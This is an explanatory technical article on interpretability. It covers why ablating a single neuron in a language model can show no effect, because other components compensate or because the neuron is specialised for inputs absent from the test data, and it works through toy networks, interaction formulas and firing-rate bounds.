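# Neurons whose removal changes nothing: compensation by other neurons or specialisation for inputs missing from the test data

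## What it means for a neuron to have no measurable effect

A neural network is a large calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, which later parts of the network use. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers often use ablation, which means overwriting its activation in the trained network, without altering the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes. Anyone can do this to each neuron of an artificial network in turn. Neuroscientists would like to do the same to single cells, but it is technically hard in a living brain.

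Removing a single neuron usually changes little. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews ablation experiments on image classifiers and reports that most single neurons have little impact on accuracy. Language models behave similarly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off six randomly chosen neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B barely changed most of its predictions.

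An ablation measures a neuron's effect only on a particular evaluation set, the inputs on which the researcher compares the intact network with the altered one. If removing the neuron changes nothing there, it may still not be redundant. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss, or the neuron may act on inputs that the evaluation set lacks. If other parts compensate, deleting the neuron is harmless until a later deletion removes the substitute. If the neuron is a specialist, deleting it has already damaged the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody tested. Explanations of the model can also go wrong, because a neuron dismissed as unused may govern what the model does in an untested situation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that experiments of this kind support no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used.

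### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds a result to it, but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

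Because the residual stream is a running sum, we can split the final vector into the contributions of each component. We can split the logits in the same way, apart from a normalisation step just before the end.

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The neurons are in the MLP, which processes each token position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron as having a key, which is the pattern it detects in the residual stream, and a value, which is the vector it adds to the stream when it finds that pattern. The value vector is fixed after training, and the neuron's activation scales it.

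In most recent models the detecting side is slightly more complicated. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic for the "gated" neurons of models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Such a neuron has two reading vectors, *g* and *w*, and one output vector, *v*. Given the normalised stream *x*, its activation is

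*a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*w* · *x*),

and it adds *a* × *v* to the stream. Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. So *g* works roughly as a switch, and *w* sets the size and sign of what goes in. A neuron might, for instance, write the direction for the word "review" only when a verb is likely to come next. The activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all.

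Unlike a neuron, an attention head has no single activation and no fixed output vector. It carries information from one token's stream to another's, and what it writes depends on which earlier tokens it draws from. Several of the best-known findings about compensation come from attention heads or entire attention layers, so applying them to single neurons requires separate evidence.

### Ways to switch a neuron off

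Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, because the rest of the network still needs a number there. No replacement is neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common choices. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the input of interest and averages 3 over some collection of text. Zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 3. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input drawn at random, say 0.5.

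Each ablation method has a drawback. Zero is an arbitrary value, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and later components may depend on the neuron's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation uses a value the neuron really takes, but on a different text. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is damage from the replacement value itself, when it leads later components to treat the input as a different input or as something unlike anything in training. Only deletion reflects the neuron's importance, and the methods mix the two harms in different proportions, so they can give different results for the same component.

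### Ways to measure the effect

The most general measure is the change in loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the evaluation set. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is right. The logit difference is the gap between the scores of two chosen tokens, typically the right answer and a plausible wrong one. KL divergence measures how much the ablation changes the model's entire distribution over next tokens, and is zero only if the distribution stays the same.

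Accuracy is the least sensitive of these measures. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On average, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, which gives odds of about 35 to 1. If an ablation reduced that gap by a full point, the odds would fall to about 13 to 1. This is a substantial change, but the right name would still have the higher logit on a typical sentence, so accuracy would not change.

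Finer measures can also miss effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that switching between probability and logit difference changed which components counted as important, and that probability could miss components that make the right answer less likely. A report that a neuron "has no effect" is therefore incomplete unless it states the measure, the evaluation set and the value that replaced the neuron's activation.

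### Direct and total effect

A neuron's total effect is the change in the output when someone ablates the neuron and lets the rest of the network run. Its direct effect is only what the neuron itself adds directly to the output, with every later component held at its value from the intact run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) take both definitions from causal inference and apply them to the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

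A component's direct and total effects can differ in either direction. An early-layer component may have almost no direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because a dozen later components depend on its output. Misleading null results come from the opposite case, where later components compensate and the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5 if later components didn't change their outputs. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored the other 0.3. The head's direct effect is 0.5, but ablation alone measures only its total effect of 0.2.

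McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how the total effect of ablating a component could be zero. One component writes *x* = 1, a later component writes *f*, and the output is *x* + *f*. In one version, *f* is 0 while *x* is intact and becomes 1 when someone sets *x* to 0, so the output is 1 either way. In another version, *f* is always −*x*, so the output is 0 either way. Ablating *x* therefore has a total effect of exactly zero in both versions, although the network preserves *x*'s contribution to the output in the first and cancels it even before the ablation in the second.

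### What a null result can mean

Several components may work as parallel copies, all doing the same job at the same time, each sufficient on its own, so that losing one changes nothing. Shilov and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons, spread over six layers, promote words starting with a vowel after the word "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six gives a median KL divergence of 4.99. They describe the six as voting, a looser arrangement than strict copies, because removing several can disrupt the prediction even when others remain. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a case that looks closer to strict copies. In two small Llama models, masking any proper subset of four particular neurons did only mild harm, while masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

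In self-repair, later components change their behaviour after the ablation and do a job they were not doing before, as in Rushing and Nanda's example. Self-repair can also occur without a substitute. Rushing and Nanda attribute a sizeable share of the repair they measured, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation step. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including the evidence for the correct token. This report counts both self-repair and parallel copies as compensation, meaning that other components supply what the ablated one supplied.

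Self-repair is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues estimate that it restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers of their model, where it was strongest, and Rushing and Nanda found it noisy from one token to the next. Self-repair can easily make a large effect small, but reducing the average effect to almost exactly zero would require more thorough repair than these experiments typically found.

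A narrowly specialised neuron can have no measurable effect even if no other neuron compensates for its removal, because it affects the output only on a small class of inputs and the evaluation set contains few or none of them. Shilov and colleagues found a group of eleven neurons that helps to complete commands in the typesetting language LaTeX. An evaluation set of newspaper articles would contain no such commands, so it would not show the effect of removing those neurons. Barrett and colleagues describe a related pattern in image networks. When researchers looked at the class of image most affected by a neuron's removal instead of overall accuracy, they found that some highly selective neurons were critical for individual classes, although many others were still unimportant.

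The neuron may also be inert, meaning that removing it never changes the output, whatever the input and whichever other neurons are also removed. This is what people often mean by "redundant", and it is by far the strongest of these claims. We can confirm it from the weights if the neuron's output vector is all zeros. Without that kind of evidence, testing can't establish that a neuron is inert, because no evaluation set covers every possible input.

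Removing a neuron may have an effect that the measurement is too coarse to detect. Accuracy on 1,000 questions changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points. If removing a neuron adds 2 to the loss on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00002, which is easy to mistake for rounding error. A narrowly specialised neuron can therefore seem to have no effect even when the evaluation set contains the inputs it responds to.

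Finally, removing a neuron can appear to have no effect because of the value chosen to replace its activation. Consider a neuron whose activation is 3 on every input. It always adds the same vector to the residual stream, and later layers may well depend on that vector. Mean ablation cannot reveal this dependence, because it replaces 3 with 3. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in entries of the residual stream rather than in neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, a handful of these entries take extremely large and nearly constant values. Setting them to their means left perplexity on a standard text collection unchanged at 5.47, while setting them to zero made it infinite.

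### The component that loses its job and the one that takes it over

Self-repair involves two kinds of component: those that normally perform a task and those that take over when the first are removed. They are easy to confuse because ablating either kind alone can have no measurable effect. Wang and colleagues found both in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads they called Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had begun to write the name instead, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads.

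In the intact model, the Name Movers move the name to the output. Their direct effect is large, and their total effect is small only because other heads compensate when they are ablated. A backup head normally does not move the name, so ablating it changes nothing and no compensation is needed. Such a dormant backup gains its effect when the Name Movers are removed. "No effect when ablated" describes both kinds of head fairly well, but their direct effects in the intact model distinguish them. The same distinction applies to neurons. The word "redundant" blurs it badly, since it could mean a neuron that contributes to the output but is replaceable, or one that contributes nothing until something else fails.

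### Circuits and their three tests

Researchers often ablate neurons to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour of a model. Most of the circuits first found in language models consisted of attention heads, because many people thought single neurons were too hard to interpret. That has changed recently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control whether Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject.

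Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Their toy example, which helps explain the tests, is a model with two identical chains of components, either of which can produce the behaviour alone.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that its circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. In the toy case, one chain is perfectly faithful by itself, so a researcher who applied only this test would not discover the other chain.

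A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes. Wang and colleagues test this by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model, and checking that the two still perform alike whichever of the circuit's components they remove. The toy case fails this test because removing the known chain leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still uses the other chain. In a simpler version, Arora and colleagues ablate the whole circuit and check that the model does no better than with everything ablated.

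Minimality requires that every component in the circuit be needed, meaning that removing it makes a clear difference once some set of other components has been removed. Removing the others first is essential because, in the toy model with both chains intact, ablating any single component has no effect. A researcher who kept only the components that had an effect when ablated alone would end up with an empty circuit.

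## Why one ablation on one data set cannot separate the explanations

A network with four neurons is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, a common feature *x* and a rare feature *r*, and each is either 0 or 1. The evaluation set includes inputs with *x* = 0 and inputs with *x* = 1, but *r* is 0 in every one of them. The neurons are:

- *a* = *x*
- *b* = ReLU(*x* − *a*), in a later layer than *a*
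- *s* = *r*
- *d* = ReLU(*x* + *r* − 5)

The output is *a* + *b* + *s*. ReLU, a common activation function, returns positive numbers unchanged and zero for negative ones. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Since *x* + *r* never exceeds 2, *d* never fires.

On an evaluation input with *x* = 1, neuron *a* is 1, the other three are 0, and the output is 1. If a researcher sets *a* to 0, neuron *b* computes 1 − 0 instead of 1 − 1, so it rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Setting *b*, *s* or *d* to 0 changes nothing, because each is already 0. When *x* = 0, all four neurons are 0, so ablating any of them changes nothing.

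The four single ablations therefore give the same result, although *a* produces the output, *b* is a dormant backup, *s* is a specialist and *d* is inert. Ablating *a* and *b* together lowers the output from 1 to 0 when *x* = 1, which shows that *b* can replace *a*. Ablating *s* lowers the output by 1 when *r* = 1, which shows that *s* responds to those inputs. There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to ablate and four possible inputs, so 64 runs test this network completely, and *d* makes no difference in any of them.

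| Neuron | Fires on the evaluation set? | Ablated alone, evaluation set | Ablated with others, evaluation set | Ablated alone, inputs with *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes, when *x* = 1 | No change | With *b*: output falls from 1 to 0 when *x* = 1 | No change |
| *b* | No | No change | With *a*: output falls from 1 to 0 when *x* = 1 | No change |
| *s* | No | No change | Adds nothing to any other ablation | Output falls by 1 |
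| *d* | No | No change | Adds nothing to any other ablation | No change |

A researcher who only ran joint ablations on the evaluation set would have missed *s*, however many they ran, and one who only tried new inputs would have missed *b*. Either search can miss a neuron that the other would find easily.

Joint ablation gives the same result for *a* and *b*, so it doesn't show which is the backup. Measuring direct effects does show this, as with the Name Mover Heads. Removing *a* while holding *b* at zero lowers the output by 1, which is the direct effect of *a*.

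The null result for *a* depends on replacing its activation with zero. Suppose *x* is 1 in half of the evaluation set, so that mean ablation sets *a* to 0.5. When *x* = 1, *b* supplies the missing 0.5. When *x* = 0, *b* cannot subtract the extra 0.5, so the output is 0.5 instead of 0.

### Two causes, each sufficient

Parallel copies can be shown with a different toy network, in which two neurons both equal *x* and the output is their sum, capped at 1. When *x* = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1 and the same output, while removing both gives 0. The test that revealed *a* fails here because either copy alone is enough to reach the cap, so each has a direct effect of zero.

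Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a smoother version, in which two neurons feed a later unit whose response levels off. Suppose, for example, that the unit's response is 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*), where *t* is −5 when neither neuron is active and rises by 10 for each active neuron. The response is almost exactly 1 with both active, 0.993 with one and 0.007 with none. Removing one neuron lowers the response by less than 0.01, while removing both lowers it by 0.99. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time and sets the threshold for importance at 0.01 would therefore discard both.

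Mueller traces the difficulty to the idea of causation behind ablation experiments. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, an effect depends on a cause if it occurs when the cause does and would not have occurred without it. Ablation tests the second condition. The account has trouble with what philosophers call overdetermination. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw.

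If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, that is preemption. Mueller classes self-repair and the backup heads in GPT-2 small as preemption, and the toy network's *a* and *b* also fit. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the preempting cause and misses only the backup. That is right when the backup makes up for only part of the loss, as it usually does in real models. In the toy network, *b* makes up for all of the loss when *a* is removed, so ablation misses both.

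As a remedy, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed holding some of the other variables fixed, as "witnesses", while testing one cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies this method to automated decisions. With *b* as a witness, fixed at its actual value of zero, removing *a* does lower the output. This is the same as the direct-effect measurement. For parallel copies, removing one while holding the other at its actual value of 1 leaves the output at the cap, so the researcher has to remove both.

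Mueller recommends injecting activity as well as removing it. When *x* = 0, setting one parallel copy to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so that copy is sufficient even though it is not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs a similar case, where patching any single carrier of some information is sufficient for an effect, but ablating any single carrier does not remove it. Injection is less informative about the original four neurons. Forcing either *b* or *s* to 1 raises the output by 1, so the test detects both neurons but cannot distinguish the backup from the specialist.

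Mueller argues that ablation studies can miss a partial cause even if removing it always has at least a small effect, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components matters, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation studies would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

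It is less clear how often true overdetermination occurs. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several components often add up, so that removing any one of them has a detectable effect. The four neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* are closer to overdetermination, because the model was severely damaged only when all four were removed.

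In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in the activations of twelve selected neurons from a question about the first step alone often made the model prefer the wrong answer, "France". This worked for 28 questions across the three models, and for 17 of them, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough. The experiment shows that different groups can force the same wrong answer, but it doesn't show that two groups each produce the right answer in normal use.

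### What measurements of the intact network leave out

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves in its first proposition that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can agree exactly on three standard measurements: the unit's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the unit alone. A unit here is a neuron, an attention head or any other component that adds to the residual stream. These measurements therefore cannot always replace joint ablations, which take a lot of compute.

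The proof is a small construction. Let *k* be the backup's activation and *n* the irrelevant unit's, and let both equal 1. Let *q* be 1 while some primary set of components is present and 0 once a researcher removes it. The logits are

base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *k*] × *w*,

where *w* is a fixed direction, for instance one that favours the right answer. In the intact model *q* = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *k*. The derivative with respect to *k* is therefore zero, and so is the effect of ablating the backup. Both are also zero for the irrelevant unit, because *n* doesn't appear in the formula at all. Any score that uses only these measurements must rate the two units equally.

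Removing the primary set makes *q* = 0. The bracket becomes *k*, which is 1, so the logits stay the same. Ablating the backup as well removes the contribution *w*, but ablating the irrelevant unit still changes nothing.

Gong and colleagues' backup is always active, whereas *b* in the toy network is inactive until *a* is removed. So a neuron can fire on every input and still be a dormant backup, if something later in the network cancels its effect.

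The proposition establishes only that such cases exist, not how common they are. Gong and colleagues' three measurements also do not include the network's weights. Anyone who could read the formula would see that it contains *k* and not *n*. For a trained transformer, the equivalent would be working out how a unit's output interacts with everything in the layers above it, which is far harder than reading a one-line formula.

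In the toy network, the backup neuron *b* and the specialist *s* both have an activation of 0 and an ablation effect of 0 on the evaluation set. The output's derivative with respect to each is 1, because each is a term in the output sum. These three measurements therefore cannot distinguish a backup from a specialist either. The third silent neuron, *d*, would have the same measurements if the output sum included it.

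Statistics of a neuron's activity mislead in other ways. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) discusses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the correct class. Two neurons with identical activations can both score highly, although ablation misses them because the network could do without either one if it adjusted the other's outgoing weights. In the paper's opposite example, the class depends on whether two binary neurons differ, but each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class. If the network computes its answer from that difference, fixing either neuron at zero would leave it right only half the time, so ablation would detect both neurons.

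### How an effect changes when other components are missing

Gong and colleagues' second proposition says what a researcher measures by ablating a unit after removing other components. Write *E*(*M*) for the effect of ablating a set *M*, meaning the intact logits minus the logits after the ablation. The interaction between two units is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

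*I*(*u*, *v*) = *E*(*u*, *v*) − *E*(*u*) − *E*(*v*).

For three units, the interaction is their joint effect minus the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. Larger sets follow the same pattern, so the joint effect of any set is the sum of its single effects and all the interactions within it.

Suppose a researcher removes a set *P* and then also removes *u*. The additional effect of losing *u* is *E*(*P* and *u*) − *E*(*P*). Each of these is a sum of single effects and interactions, and every term that doesn't involve *u* appears in both and cancels. What remains is

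*E*(*u* given *P* removed) = *E*(*u*) + Σ *I*(*u*, *p*) + Σ *I*(*u*, *p*, *p′*) + …

*E*(*u*) is the effect of ablating *u* alone. The sum over *I*(*u*, *p*) adds, for each member *p* of the removed set *P*, the change in *u*'s effect when only that member is missing. The sum over *I*(*u*, *p*, *p′*) adds, for each pair of members, the further change that appears only when both are missing. The series continues up to a single interaction between *u* and the whole of *P*. Together, the terms after *E*(*u*) equal the change in *u*'s effect caused by removing *P*.

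In the toy network with *x* = 1, *E*(*a*) and *E*(*b*) are both 0 and *E*(*a*, *b*) is 1, so *I*(*a*, *b*) is 1. Removing *b* after *a* therefore has an effect of 0 + 1 = 1. For *s* and *d* every term is zero, so removing *a* first distinguishes *b* from *s* and *d* but leaves *s* and *d* indistinguishable.

The formula reduces the number of measurements the search needs. If *P* has three members, seven interactions link them to *u*, but their total can be found without measuring each one. It is the difference between running the damaged network with *u* and without it, minus the single-ablation effect. Gong and colleagues rank units by how much the size of their effect grows, and in GPT-2 small this located the known backup heads much better than scores from the intact model did.

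The total can still be zero when its parts are not, because interactions can have opposite signs. Consider a network with *a*₁ = *x*, *a*₂ = *x* and *b* = ReLU(*a*₂ − *a*₁), whose output is *a*₁ + *b*. When *x* = 1, removing *a*₁ activates *b* and raises its effect from 0 to 1. If the researcher removes *a*₁ and *a*₂ together, *b*'s input is 0 and its effect stays at 0. The pairwise interaction between *b* and *a*₁ is 1, which cancels the three-way interaction of −1. Removing a larger set is therefore not always a more thorough test, and the researcher has to choose the set in advance.

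*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of decomposition for experiments that replace activations with those from another input. The effect of replacing a group of components is the sum of their individual effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components. A group of twelve has 4,083 such interactions, and measuring components one at a time reveals none of them.

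### No effect on which inputs?

All of this concerns combinations of components on fixed inputs, and none of it would find *s*. The formal counterpart of specialisation comes from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They define the "behavioural null-space" as the set of changes to a hidden state, the vector of activations at some layer, that leave the output alone:

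*N*(*ψ*, *X*) = all vectors *v* such that *ψ*(*h* + *v*) = *ψ*(*h*) for every *h* in *X*.

Here *ψ* is usually the rest of the network from that layer onwards, and *X* is a set of hidden states. The null-space is defined only for a given *X*. Enlarging *X* with hidden states from more inputs adds conditions that *v* must satisfy, so the null-space can shrink but never grow. This dependence on *X* is the formal basis for the specialisation explanation.

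Suppose a neuron *f* equals 1 on every input, *r* equals 1 when a rare feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the output is ReLU(*f* + *r* − 1). Ablating *f* adds the vector (−1, 0) to the hidden state (*f*, *r*). This leaves the output at 0 when *r* = 0, but changes it from 1 to 0 when *r* = 1. The vector is therefore in the null-space for states with *r* = 0, but not for all states. The neuron fires on every input but affects the output only when the rare feature is present, so a specialised neuron need not be silent on the evaluation set.

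Grant and colleagues' definition uses one fixed vector for all states, which suits *f* because its activation never varies. Most neurons' activations do vary, so ablating them subtracts a different amount on each input, and the condition has to hold for each input separately. Ablating *s* always subtracts zero on the evaluation set, so the ablation tests nothing there.

Grant and colleagues mainly study interventions that activate pathways no natural input uses, but they also define "dormant behavioral changes", which have no effect in some contexts and alter the output in others. They say that detecting all such changes is infeasible because it would mean checking every possible context.

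Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measures such a gap for input fields, rather than neurons, in a case small enough to settle completely. A classifier of handwritten digits reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, eleven blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations, the classifier needs fifteen. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in blocks outside the smaller set but receive different predictions. Many of the possible combinations would look nothing like a digit, so the larger figure matters only if such inputs can occur in use.

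Gaps in the data can also make specialised neurons look like copies of each other. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which promote the names of countries. Suppose either neuron alone is enough to promote them, and every text in the evaluation set contains both kinds of term or neither. Ablating one neuron then changes nothing and ablating both removes the effect, as with parallel copies. On a text with geographical terms but no political ones, ablating the geography neuron alone would remove the effect.

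Simas describes the same effect with two hazard sensors that always agree in the recorded data. A controller could do without either one until they disagree. Compensation and specialisation can therefore both be true of one neuron, so a successful joint ablation doesn't rule out specialisation.

### Finding something and finding nothing

One good example is enough to confirm either explanation, and others can repeat it. If ablating a neuron has no effect in the intact network but changes the output once certain other components are removed, those components were masking its effect. If ablating it alone changes the output on some new input, the neuron matters for that input. In both cases, the researcher still has to check that the change doesn't come from replacing an activation with an unnatural value.

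Failing to find either a backup or a special context for a neuron does not prove that it has the other. In the toy network, *s* has a special context but no backup, *b* has a backup but no special context, and *d* has neither.

Complete searches are possible only on a very small scale. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve chosen neurons, which shows how those twelve affect each other on the tested questions but not what the rest of the model does. Forty neurons would have about a trillion subsets. The 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs and 16 quadrillion groups of three. A full search would also have to test every combination of neurons on every text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten tokens.

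Complexity theory describes a similar imbalance. Simas proves that checking whether one input field is safe to remove is "coNP-complete" when a compact circuit computes the scores. For such problems, a counterexample is quick to verify, but nobody knows an efficient general method for confirming that none exists. Particular systems can be easier to check. The digit classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the inputs into a manageable number of regions, so Simas could settle the question without trying 4.3 billion inputs. In the toy network, we can prove from the formula for *d* that *d* never fires, without any testing.

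Unsuccessful searches still provide some evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that, for explanations that match a system exactly, adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. A failed search is more informative if it had a better chance of succeeding. If ablating a neuron changes nothing on a million independently drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence it matters on fewer than about three in a million inputs from the same source. This bound does not apply to inputs from a different source. A similar search for a backup neuron is much less informative. If a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had exactly one backup, ablating the neuron together with each of 1,000 randomly chosen partners would find that backup about 0.2% of the time.

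## Counting when neurons fire on large text collections

Before ablating a neuron, a researcher can check whether it fires at all by running the model on text and recording the activations. A single pass covers every neuron. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for models from Meta's OPT family with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so a neuron that does not fire has an activation of exactly zero.

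The text came to over 20 million tokens and included Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments, computer code, maths problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. The largest model Voita and colleagues studied has 36,864 neurons in each layer, and in some layers more than 70% of them, or over 25,000, never fired. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. The 350-million-parameter model had none. It applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block instead of before, which they suspect explains the difference. If so, the number of silent neurons depends on the model's design as well as on the text.

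Many of the early-layer neurons that did fire responded almost exclusively to a few tokens. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its firing, and if it fires at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. One fires on "weather", with or without a capital letter, and promotes continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions". Together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, and those in each layer mostly cover different tokens from those in the layers below, so most detectors are not copies of one another.

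The silent neurons could also be specialised, but for even rarer triggers. Voita and colleagues write that these neurons may be "completely dead", or may correspond to "patterns so rare that we never encountered them in our large diverse collection".

### What a silent neuron can be

If a ReLU neuron's activation is zero throughout the evaluation set, ablating it has no effect there, unless its activation is replaced with a value taken from other text.

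A neuron that is silent on these inputs contributes nothing to the network's output on them, so it cannot be a parallel copy in use, and other components cannot have compensated for its removal. It may still be a dormant backup like *b*, a specialist like *s*, or inert like *d* in the four-neuron network above.

To look for dormant backups, a researcher can ablate other components and count again. Only components earlier in the network can change a neuron's input. A layer computes all its neurons in parallel, so removing other neurons can never make a silent neuron in OPT's first layer fire, although removing attention heads might. For neurons in later layers, there are many more candidates for ablation. A neuron in the thirtieth layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has over a million neurons before it.

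If a neuron does fire, this rules out only the explanation that its triggers are missing from the text. Other components may still compensate for its removal, or something later in the network may cancel its output. A neuron can also fire often and have little effect on the model's output, which is why *Distributed Specialization* (2025) uses ablation instead of counts to look for neurons that act on rare tokens.

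### How rare an unseen trigger can be

Suppose a neuron fires on a randomly chosen token with probability *p*. The probability that it stays silent on *n* independent tokens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, such a long silence would be very unlikely. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of silence falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a million inputs, it gives the earlier figure of three in a million.

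For 20 million tokens, the bound is 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the training corpus contained roughly 180 billion tokens. A neuron firing at the bound would still fire about 27,000 times in one pass through that corpus, and about 45,000 times over the full training schedule of 300 billion tokens.

A ReLU neuron learns nothing from tokens on which its activation is zero, so a specialised neuron must have fired during training to become specialised. The count on 20 million tokens is easily compatible with this.

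The bound also applies to one neuron chosen in advance, but Voita and colleagues' count covers whole layers. If all 36,864 neurons in a layer fired at 1.5 per 10 million tokens, about 1,800 of them would stay silent by chance. To get a bound that holds for every neuron in the layer at once, we can divide the 5% by 36,864 before taking the logarithm. The bound is then about 13.5/*n*, or about 120,000 firings per neuron in one pass through OPT's training corpus.

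Both calculations assume that tokens are independent, but they aren't. A neuron that detects chess notation might fire fifty times in an article about a chess match and never in the next thousand articles. It is therefore better to count documents than tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens make 20,000 documents, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 documents in every 10,000 in which the neuron fires. The training corpus would contain 180 million documents, so the neuron could fire in up to 27,000 of them. At fifty firings per document, the total is 1.35 million, fifty times the original figure.

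A different mix of sources is a more serious problem, because adding more text of the same kind does not fix it. OPT's training corpus included novels, film subtitles, news stories and US patents, none of which Voita and colleagues list among their sources. If one such source made up 1% of the corpus, it would contain 1.8 billion tokens, and a neuron that never fired on text from other sources could still fire on any number of them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) sensibly labels a silent neuron "dead on" a particular sample, and warns that a high proportion of such neurons may mean the sample is unrepresentative.

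### Models whose neurons are almost never at zero

Firing is harder to count in most current language models because they use gated neurons, whose activation is Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*w* · *x*) or something similar and is almost never exactly zero. Nemotron-H-8B is one exception. It uses a squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of its activations were zero. The share of dead neurons could still be far lower than 93%, because if the zeros were spread evenly, every neuron would fire on about 7% of tokens.

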